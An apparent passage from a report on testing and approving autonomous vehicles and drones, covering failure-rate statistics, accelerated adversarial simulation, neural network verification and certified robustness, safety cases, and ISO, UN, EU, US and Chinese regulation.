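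The traffic model p can also be wrong. If it gives a dangerous region a tenth of its real probability, every weight there is ten times too small, and more runs won't correct the error. This is hard to avoid because traffic recordings contain little rare behaviour. A manoeuvre that happens once in a million miles has about a 90% chance of being absent from 100,000 miles of recordings, so its probability in the model is an extrapolation.

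Warner and colleagues treat their error model as a specification for the sensors, so they don't have to measure real sensor errors. The model sets the typical error along the road at 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the other car. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet this specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That is doubtful, because the model appears to draw the error at each time step independently. If so, the chance that the error stays on the same side for 30 steps in a row is about one in 500 million. A badly aligned sensor could err on the same side all day with every error within the specification.

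### Miles without a failure

A tester can avoid both problems by driving in ordinary traffic and counting failures. As with MonoRace's run of successful flights, the chance of n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn), where p is now the chance of a failure per mile. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with confidence C, the tester needs this chance to be no more than 1 − C, which gives

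$$n = \frac{-\ln(1 - C)}{p}$$

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this kind of calculation to deaths. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives its inputs as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence. With those inputs, the cars would have to drive 2.996 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

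One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars have at most half the human death rate would take 550 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

More common events can be tested over a much shorter distance. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts the crash rate of average American drivers at 1.9 per million miles. Driving 1.6 million miles without a crash would rule out a rate that high. Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, but even without a death, that distance would rule out only death rates above about three per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

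The formula also applies to simulated runs. The truck's 2,000 runs without a crash show, with 95% confidence, that it crashes in less than 0.15% of such runs. That is a weak result for a manoeuvre a truck may encounter many times a day.

Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Strictly, every software release resets the count of miles to zero. Engineers can argue that most of the old miles still count, but they need evidence about what the update changed. This matters in practice, since Waymo's school bus failures began with an update to its prediction software.

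### Accelerated testing

Feng and colleagues tried to shorten the test without losing the connection to natural traffic. Their background cars normally drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network gives the most dangerous nearby car some probability of making an adversarial manoeuvre, and otherwise the car behaves naturally. The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its time steps:

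$$w = \prod_{k=0}^{T} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here s is the traffic situation at step k, and u is what the background cars do next. Steps that leave the natural behaviour unchanged have a weight of one. The network rarely intervenes, so the weights vary much less than they would if it changed every car's behaviour at every step.

Crashes are so rare in natural traffic that a network trained on all the data gets almost no useful signal. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded the moments when no crash was close, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in one training task. The network then learned to cause crashes, which it had failed to do with the full data.

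In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.32% of runs in adversarial traffic and in 0.0000158% of runs in natural traffic. The raw adversarial crash rate was about 20,000 times too high, but after weighting, the two estimates agreed within their margins of error. Reaching a 30% margin of error took about 91,000 runs on average in adversarial traffic and 190 million in natural traffic, or about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips on a three-lane highway, the reduction was about 940-fold.

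To check the method, the researchers simulated 234 million runs in natural traffic. At the measured rate, those runs would contain about 37 crashes. That is enough to check the total to within roughly a third, but there would probably be very few crashes of some types.

They also found that a rising crash rate can be misleading. In one version, the network learned from runs that it had shaped. The crash rate rose during training, but the final weighted estimate was too low. Collecting the training runs with a fixed policy solved the problem. SADA's boosting step has a similar feedback loop, so a higher fooling rate after boosting would be a poor reason to trust an estimate based on that step.

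Feng and colleagues then tested a real car running Autoware among virtual cars on two tracks. The estimates reached the 30% margin after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. By their calculation, natural traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each track, about 100,000 times as many. Nobody can check this by driving 20 million runs. If the adversary produced some kind of failure only once in 1,000 runs, 156 runs would probably miss it.

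The estimates cover the movements of other vehicles on roads of different shapes. They don't include weather, for example, although Feng and colleagues suggest adding it once someone has collected enough natural data. A low crash probability from this test would be little evidence that a car is safe when glare blinds its camera.

### Whether the simulator agrees with the road

Importance sampling on simulated runs estimates the probability of failure in the simulator. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. A simulator gives false confidence if it is too easy and false alarms if it has unrealistic faults. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and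 safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that greater realism doesn't by itself show that simulated and real tests would give the same result.

The effect on a failure probability is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of simulated failures that would not happen on the road, and b the share of simulated passes that would fail there. Then

$$P_{road} = (1 - a)\, P_{sim} + b\, (1 - P_{sim})$$

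If the simulated probability is one in a million, false alarms can lower the result by at most one in a million, but false confidence can raise it by much more. If one simulated pass in 100,000 would fail on the road, the real probability is at least ten in a million. By the zero-failure formula, it would take about three million real runs to show that b is below one in a million. A few dozen matched runs on a test track can reveal a bad simulator, but they can't establish agreement at this level. MonoRace's simulator predicted lap times well but was poor at predicting crashes, and its error was much larger than this.

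Some recent work tries to account for the simulator's error in the guarantee. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a limit on the difference between simulated and real behaviour for every state and control input, and gives the probability that the limit holds. An engineer could then check whether a controller stays safe with errors up to that limit.

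*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) offers a guarantee that holds however inaccurate the simulator is, although a worse simulator means that the method needs more real data. The guarantee also covers an unlimited series of updates, because the permitted error probabilities of all the tests add up to a fixed total. If the first update is allowed 2.5%, the second 1.25% and so on, halving each time, the total never exceeds 5%. This would remove the need to restart the count after each release. But "safe" here means keeping a numerical penalty within a set limit, and the experiments covered three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators. Applying the method to deaths would presumably still require an enormous amount of real driving.

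### An attacker who repeats what works

These estimates all rely on p(μ), the frequency of conditions in ordinary use. An optimised sticker on a stop sign almost never occurs unless someone makes one, so importance sampling would give the resulting failure a weight of almost zero. That weight is reasonable for estimating an accident rate, but it is too low if someone prints the sticker and puts it up every night.

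Attackers can also practise in private. If 1% of their designs work, trying 300 independent designs gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, which they can then reuse. The 6.67% average success rate of hiding attacks on production cars therefore greatly underestimates the success rate of an attacker who can rent car C2 and pick one of the two patterns that worked every time. The average is more relevant to someone who must attack an unfamiliar car without practising first.

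A tester can estimate how often a particular attack succeeds, but traffic data don't show how often anyone will try it. Some researchers therefore seek a worst-case guarantee, a proof that no change within a stated set S can make the system give a wrong answer. Such a guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker knows or how many designs they try, as long as the attack stays within S.

### What verifiers can prove

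A verifier starts with the range of values that each input may take and calculates the range that each neuron can reach. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its value must be between 0.5 and 1.1. If the ranges at the output include no wrong answer, the verifier has proved the property for every permitted input, including those that nobody tested.

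The calculated ranges are usually too wide because they ignore some of the connections between neurons. The best tools therefore tighten the ranges and split the problem into smaller cases until they have proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared such tools on standard problems. The table shows some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

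| Network | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Quadrotor control | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition, moved camera | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Reduced version of YOLOv2 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Proofs are now feasible for small control networks. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each, and the quadrotor problem is smaller still. MonoRace's control network is probably a similar size. But a proof about one of its decisions wouldn't show that the drone completes a lap, which takes thousands of decisions and depends on accurate position estimates.

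The results for perception are much weaker. Two of the three traffic sign networks correctly classified more than 95% of ordinary German test images, yet α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 robustness claims and proved none. The claims covered only nine images, and some allowed fairly large pixel changes, so 36 out of 45 isn't the share of road signs an attacker could get misclassified.

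The YOLO result used images of only 52 by 52 pixels and a network much smaller than the original, so it is less of an improvement than it appears. The proof also requires only that at least one box still identifies the right object, so it doesn't rule out phantom objects elsewhere in the image. For the moved camera, the proofs cover movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas carmakers may mount the same cameras half a metre lower on a different model.

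A proof can also not hold for the software that runs in the car, because computers round numbers. On the cruise control problems, α,β-CROWN refuted 16 claims and proved the other 34, while two other tools refuted 17, so at least one claim received opposite verdicts. The rules allow this when a counterexample works only within a small numerical tolerance. The verifiers can have bugs too. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result and NeuralSAT gave 94. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require tools to produce proofs of their positive results.

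### Guarantees for larger networks

Randomised smoothing can provide guarantees for image classifiers that are too large for most verifiers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the radius within which the answer can't change as

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2} \left( \Phi^{-1}(s_1) - \Phi^{-1}(s_2) \right)$$

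where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The tester chooses s₁ as a cautious lower estimate of the share of copies in the leading class and s₂ as a cautious upper estimate for the runner-up. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and it holds with a chosen level of confidence.

With σ at 0.25, s₁ at 99% and s₂ at 1%, the radius is about 0.58 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. If the attack is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.58 allows each pixel value to change by less than half a brightness step, where the full range is 255 steps. A sticker that changes 1,000 pixels by half the brightness range has a size of about 27, almost 50 times the radius, so the guarantee does not cover it.

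Smoothing is also slow. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report that it typically takes tens of thousands of passes through the network per image. At 30 frames a second, even 10,000 passes per frame would require 300,000 passes a second. They replace most of the sampling with a calculation that reduces the computation by nearly a factor of ten, and by up to a factor of 494 on small computers. This makes certification on a vehicle more realistic, but their results are for classifiers, and a car also has to locate objects.

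Certified defences for object detectors are still at an early stage, according to *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026). A detector produces a varying number of boxes and removes overlapping ones, so a small change in one score can change which box it keeps. The paper's method limits how much a change in the input can alter the output of most of the network, but it doesn't restrict the part that positions the boxes, and it provides no certificate. With adversarial training, it scored up to 15 points higher than an ordinary detector under attacks it hadn't trained on. This is evidence of better robustness, although a stronger attack might still succeed.

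Other certificates deal with patches directly. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes classifiers that guarantee an alarm whenever a permitted patch changes the class of a certified image. The alarm doesn't restore the correct class, so the car still needs a safe response. An attacker might also set off alarms just to make the car stop.

The engineers issue these certificates for clean images before deployment. On the road, the car receives only the current image, which may contain a patch, so it can't check whether the clean version would have had a certificate. The engineers can report what share of their test images they certified, but whether that share holds in traffic depends on how well those images represent the road.

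## How failure findings enter the decision to deploy

A developer who learns that a car leaves its lane when its camera sits a few centimetres too high can fix the fault, restrict where the car drives or accept the risk. Where the law requires approval, an official must then judge that choice. The developer and the official usually have no maximum failure rate to compare the finding with, so they rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

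The argument starts from a broad claim, such as "this robotaxi is acceptably safe in this city", and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. One might be that the car detects a pedestrian early enough to stop. A failure found in a simulator search is evidence against a particular claim. The developer then has to change the car, narrow the claim (to dry roads, for example) or show that another part of the car prevents harm, as trackers often did in the stop-sign tests.

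The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want the system approved. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people involved in the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Adversarial search helps correct this bias because it looks for evidence against the claim that the system is safe, but only if the developer includes the results in the safety case.

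### Four standards without a pass mark

Carmakers have long used ISO 26262 for faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation. In the standard, a triggering condition is something that exposes such a weakness, such as low sun behind a white lorry. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups. When a search program finds a failure, that scenario moves from the unknown hazardous group to the known one.

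ISO 21448 requires developers to set an acceptance criterion, such as a crash rate below that of human drivers, and to derive a testing target from it, but developers choose the values. The standard does not cover cyberattacks, which other standards address.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case. It lists many topics that the safety case must address or justify omitting, along with common mistakes, and it requires an independent assessment. Developers must also choose indicators that would show, once the cars are on the road, that a claim in the safety case was wrong. Phil Koopman, who led the drafting, and his colleagues deliberately set no pass mark for driving performance. The safety case must include a security plan, but UL 4600 doesn't prescribe which attacks to test.

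ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as addressing unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs from an AI system, among other causes. A lane-keeping network that fails when its camera moves fits that description. The specification's final draft has sections on designing thresholds and combining numerical targets with qualitative arguments, which suggests developers derive their own limits here too. All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles* adds that the specification makes simulation an essential part of the evidence and requires monitoring after release.

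ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers deliberate attacks. Under it, engineers list what an attacker could target, work out possible attack paths, and rate each one for feasibility and harm. They then decide whether to remove the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it. The standard has example scales for these ratings, but a high score doesn't automatically stop a launch.

None of the four sets a maximum attack success rate. This is defensible because these rates vary so much with the sign, the speed and the attacker. But a company could choose a lenient criterion and meet it easily, so it matters a lot who reviews that choice.

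### A camera that sits too high

Suppose a search like SADA's finds that a driving policy leaves its lane when the camera is more than 4 cm above or below its intended height. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps follow ISO 21448.

The engineers first record the hazard, with the camera's height as the triggering condition and a collision as the possible harm. They then need to know how many cars on the road have a camera height error of more than 4 cm. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, about one car in 16,000 will, or about six in a fleet of 100,000, but those six could fail on every trip. This may be an underestimate, because a heavy load or a badly fitted replacement windscreen can move a camera much further than factory variation does.

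A mounting limit would address camera-height errors from the factory, but not those caused by the load or the windscreen. The developer could add a check that measures the camera's height and keeps the system off if the error exceeds 3 cm. Under the same bell curve, this would disable the system in about 270 of the 100,000 cars, including 264 that would have driven normally. Retraining the policy on images from many heights would avoid most of these unnecessary shutoffs. VR-Drive's results suggest that this can work, though they come from an open-loop test.

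A retrained policy needs a fresh search, because retraining may have changed its weak points. The search should also vary several settings together, since the new policy might cope with 5 cm of height error or 1° of tilt but not both at once. If 3,000 random runs within the permitted range then produce no failure, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of such runs would fail.

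The safety case should state what risk remains, for example that the result depends on workshops recalibrating the camera after a repair. The European Union's approval form for driverless vehicles has an entry for the uncertainty of test results, and the EU also requires manufacturers to have a process for managing wear, especially of sensors. A manufacturer could therefore describe the camera problem in its application.

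### A laser aimed at the lidar

The removal attack by Sato and colleagues, which hid a pedestrian from a lidar, has to be assessed differently because it happens only if someone brings a laser. ISO/SAE 21434's optional points scale rates an attack by the time, skill, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires, with more points for a harder attack. The table shows one plausible rating for inventing the attack and another for repeating it with a finished device.

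| Factor | Inventing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Custom-built: 7 | Custom-built: 7 |
| Total | 34 | 15 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium |

The harm is severe whether someone invents the attack or repeats it, because a pedestrian could die. On the standard's example 1-to-5 risk scale, inventing the attack scores 2 and repeating it scores 4. A team that rated only the original research could reasonably accept the risk, then find a year later that someone was selling the device. The score for repeating the attack is the better basis for assessing a car that will be on the road for 15 years.

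Sato and colleagues recommend a software check as one countermeasure. If it recognised the attack and slowed the car, the likely harm would fall from severe to perhaps moderate, and the score from 4 to 2. But an attacker could then use the same laser to stop cars at will, so the engineers have to rate that as a separate attack. They also have to test the check against an attacker who knows how it works. PercepGuard, one of the defences against the umbrella attack on drones, failed almost completely against such an attacker.

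After launch, the company needs enough raw lidar data to recognise an attack, and it should repeat the rating when cheaper equipment appears. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), on vehicle security, makes part of this a legal duty by requiring manufacturers to detect attacks, keep data for forensic analysis and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

### What the UN's security rule covers

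Regulation 155 is binding in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. Before approving a vehicle type, the authority must check the manufacturer's risk assessment and test a sample of the defences on a vehicle. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer overlooked a listed threat, left an identified risk without proportionate protection or didn't sufficiently test its defences.

The list includes "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", which naturally describes a laser attack on a lidar. It is less clear whether the rule covers a patterned sticker on a stop sign, because it defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and the sticker doesn't tamper with the car's components. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so a strict authority could insist that they include stickers, though a lenient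 one might not. ISO 21448 wouldn't clearly cover stickers either, because they are a deliberate attack.

The EU's NIS Cooperation Group (2026) warned that a supplier under government pressure could hide malicious changes in an ordinary software update. It considers type approval, which was designed mainly for traffic safety, insufficient protection against this.

### The new UN rules and EU approval

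UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved two sets of rules for wider uses. One is a regulation that binds the countries applying it, and the other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to adopt (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

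The binding version, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case, undergo an audit of their safety management and monitor their vehicles after launch. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain how they apply that standard and does not presume that any one approach is better. The choice of driver model could therefore decide whether a finding counts against the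 car, as it did in the tests of CARS.

The EU has had approval rules for driverless systems since 2022. A footnote in the rules suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, which is the closest thing to a general pass mark. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, less than half the American rate. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 14 months of continuous driving by 3,000 cars. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them.

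The rules are firmer about particular situations. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above

$$\frac{v_{rel}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where v_rel is the difference in speed, β the car's maximum braking, ρ its reaction time and τ the time it takes to reach full braking. For an ordinary car the rules set these last three values at 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. With a speed difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. The car must meet it whatever the weather, provided the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

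This gives an adversarial search a clear target. A crash above the limit is normally a breach, however rare the situation, though one just below it may be excusable. Manufacturers can use other values if they document them and show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

Under the EU's small-series scheme for driverless vehicles, a manufacturer can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that cap first for cars that park themselves. These cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. Such a strict rule is easier to meet at parking speeds because the car can nearly always stop in time. The approval authority sets the pass marks for the tests.

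Cross-border approval may also become easier. European Parliament committees have backed draft rules under which member states would recognise each other's permissions to test and deploy automated vehicles, and the full Parliament is expected to vote in December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to type-approved vehicles, but the Commission must take these high-risk requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules for AI safety components. The duty would reach carmakers through those rules.

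### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, not the person in the car, responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The government must write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads safer overall. The Act sets no numerical safety limit. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so in December 2026 it was still preparing the detailed rules.

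The United States has no approval stage comparable to Europe's. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a defect. Inside Global Tech reports that no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems was in force in May 2026. A failure found before launch may therefore never reach a federal official, and the federal government has most of its influence after cars are on the road. NHTSA has asked for comments on the UN template, and its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that countries that support the template are expected to start adopting it or explain why they can't.

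California requires permits for testing self-driving cars and for using them in public service, and its Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or restrict those permits. The department used that power against Cruise in 2023 and against Waymo's driverless freeway trips in November 2026. The state's Public Utilities Commission regulates paid passenger service.

China helped lead the drafting of the UN template and plans stricter rules at home. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the industry ministry was working on mandatory standards with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. China's mandatory vehicle security standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

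### Autonomous drones

Drone rules focus more on the flight than on the software. The EU sorts flights into "open", "specific" and "certified" categories, in order of risk. A fully autonomous drone, with no pilot able to intervene, can't fly in the open category. In the specific category, the operator usually has to assess the danger to people on the ground and other aircraft, and riskier flights require stronger evidence. In the United States, the ordinary rules for small commercial drones require a remote pilot who can direct the aircraft.

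A consumer drone that follows its owner may satisfy these rules because the owner can take control. That would offer little protection against the patterned umbrella in *FlyTrap* if the owner noticed too late that the drone was flying towards the target. Aviation rules in Europe and the United States generally don't cover indoor races, like those in Abu Dhabi, and the organisers decide what is safe enough. Neither set of rules gives a maximum success rate for adversarial attacks.

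### Whether one repeatable failure should block approval

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known case for judging automated cars by their average safety. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), they modelled hundreds of possible futures to compare introducing the cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Introducing the cars earlier saved more lives in most of these futures, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. Regulators may be too cautious because the deaths automated cars cause are easier to see than the deaths they prevent.

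Adversarial testing strengthens this argument in one way, because every system examined so far has failed under some condition, and proofs of robustness cover only small networks or tiny changes to the input. A regulator who refused approval after any repeatable failure would probably never approve anything. Human drivers also fail in repeatable ways, such as falling asleep, and they still get licences.

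Koopman argues that a better average safety record is not enough, because self-driving cars could reduce total deaths while killing more pedestrians or children, for example. He also thinks a computer driver should meet the same duty of care as a human driver. A person who repeatedly drives past stopped school buses can't use a good accident record as a defense in court.

Sweden's transport authority took a similar position on a narrower issue, urging the EU to reject Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving system unless Tesla removes its ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). This problem is easier to fix than most, because Tesla could presumably limit the speed in software, whereas nobody knows how to make a camera network immune to every adversarial pattern. The European Transport Safety Council objects more broadly to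 allowing hands-off driving in cities across the EU based on one national approval (ETSC, 2026, *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*).

Kalra and Groves have the better argument about failures that are rare, accidental and expensive to remove. Their argument is weaker when someone can cause the failure at will, because the average from ordinary driving doesn't include deliberate attacks. It also does little to justify accepting a known failure that the company could cheaply prevent. Restricting where the cars drive is an alternative to accepting a failure or delaying deployment for a long time. If a tenth of a fleet's benefit comes from freeway driving, banning freeway trips gives up only that tenth, while suspending the whole service gives up all of it. California has taken this approach with Waymo, whose cars can still drive on city streets.

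Restricting where a car drives prevents a failure only if the car can recognise the places where it would occur. A company can easily keep its cars off freeways, but it would find it much harder to keep them away from a sticker that someone might put on any stop sign in the city. For the sticker, it would need a technical defence or a good reason to think that the harm would be small.

Britain's law allows for both positions because it sets one aim for the vehicles and another for the roads. It doesn't specify what to do when a fleet meets both aims on average but still fails in one repeatable way. Officials will have to decide that case by case, and the reasons they give for their first few decisions may matter more than the wording of the Act.

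### What developers publish

Waymo has published more than most companies about how it tests for collisions. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* describes how the company compares its cars with its reference driver, NIEON, in staged and simulated conflicts. In a related study of reconstructed fatal crashes, Waymo reported in 2022 that its system would have prevented 75% of them, compared with 62.5% for NIEON. NIEON is a demanding benchmark, but the crashes came from past human driving, and a search aimed at Waymo's own software could find quite different weaknesses.

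Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, has published the framework of its safety case, including claims about foreseeable misuse. Outsiders can see what the company intends to prove, but not most of the evidence. Tesla publishes the average distance its cars drive between crashes, but that figure is almost no help in judging how they respond to an attack.

Company researchers publish adversarial work, usually on systems that aren't in service. Staff at Uber's former self-driving unit helped develop AdvSim, and Nvidia researchers helped develop STRIVE. Both tested research planners. The camera studies from Mercedes-Benz and Porsche used published detectors. These papers show that people in the industry know the methods, but they don't show whether any company applied them to the software in its cars or what it found.

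Companies have good reasons to keep some results private. A pattern that fools a current car would help an attacker, and a list of weak points would interest competitors. A company could still publish the kinds of attack it tried, the number of attempts, what it counted as a successful attack, and the failure rate before and after the fix, without releasing the patterns.

Under Regulation 155, approval authorities must upload each security approval and its supporting documents to a secure database within 14 days. Authorities in other countries can study this material and dispute the result, but researchers and car buyers have no access to it.
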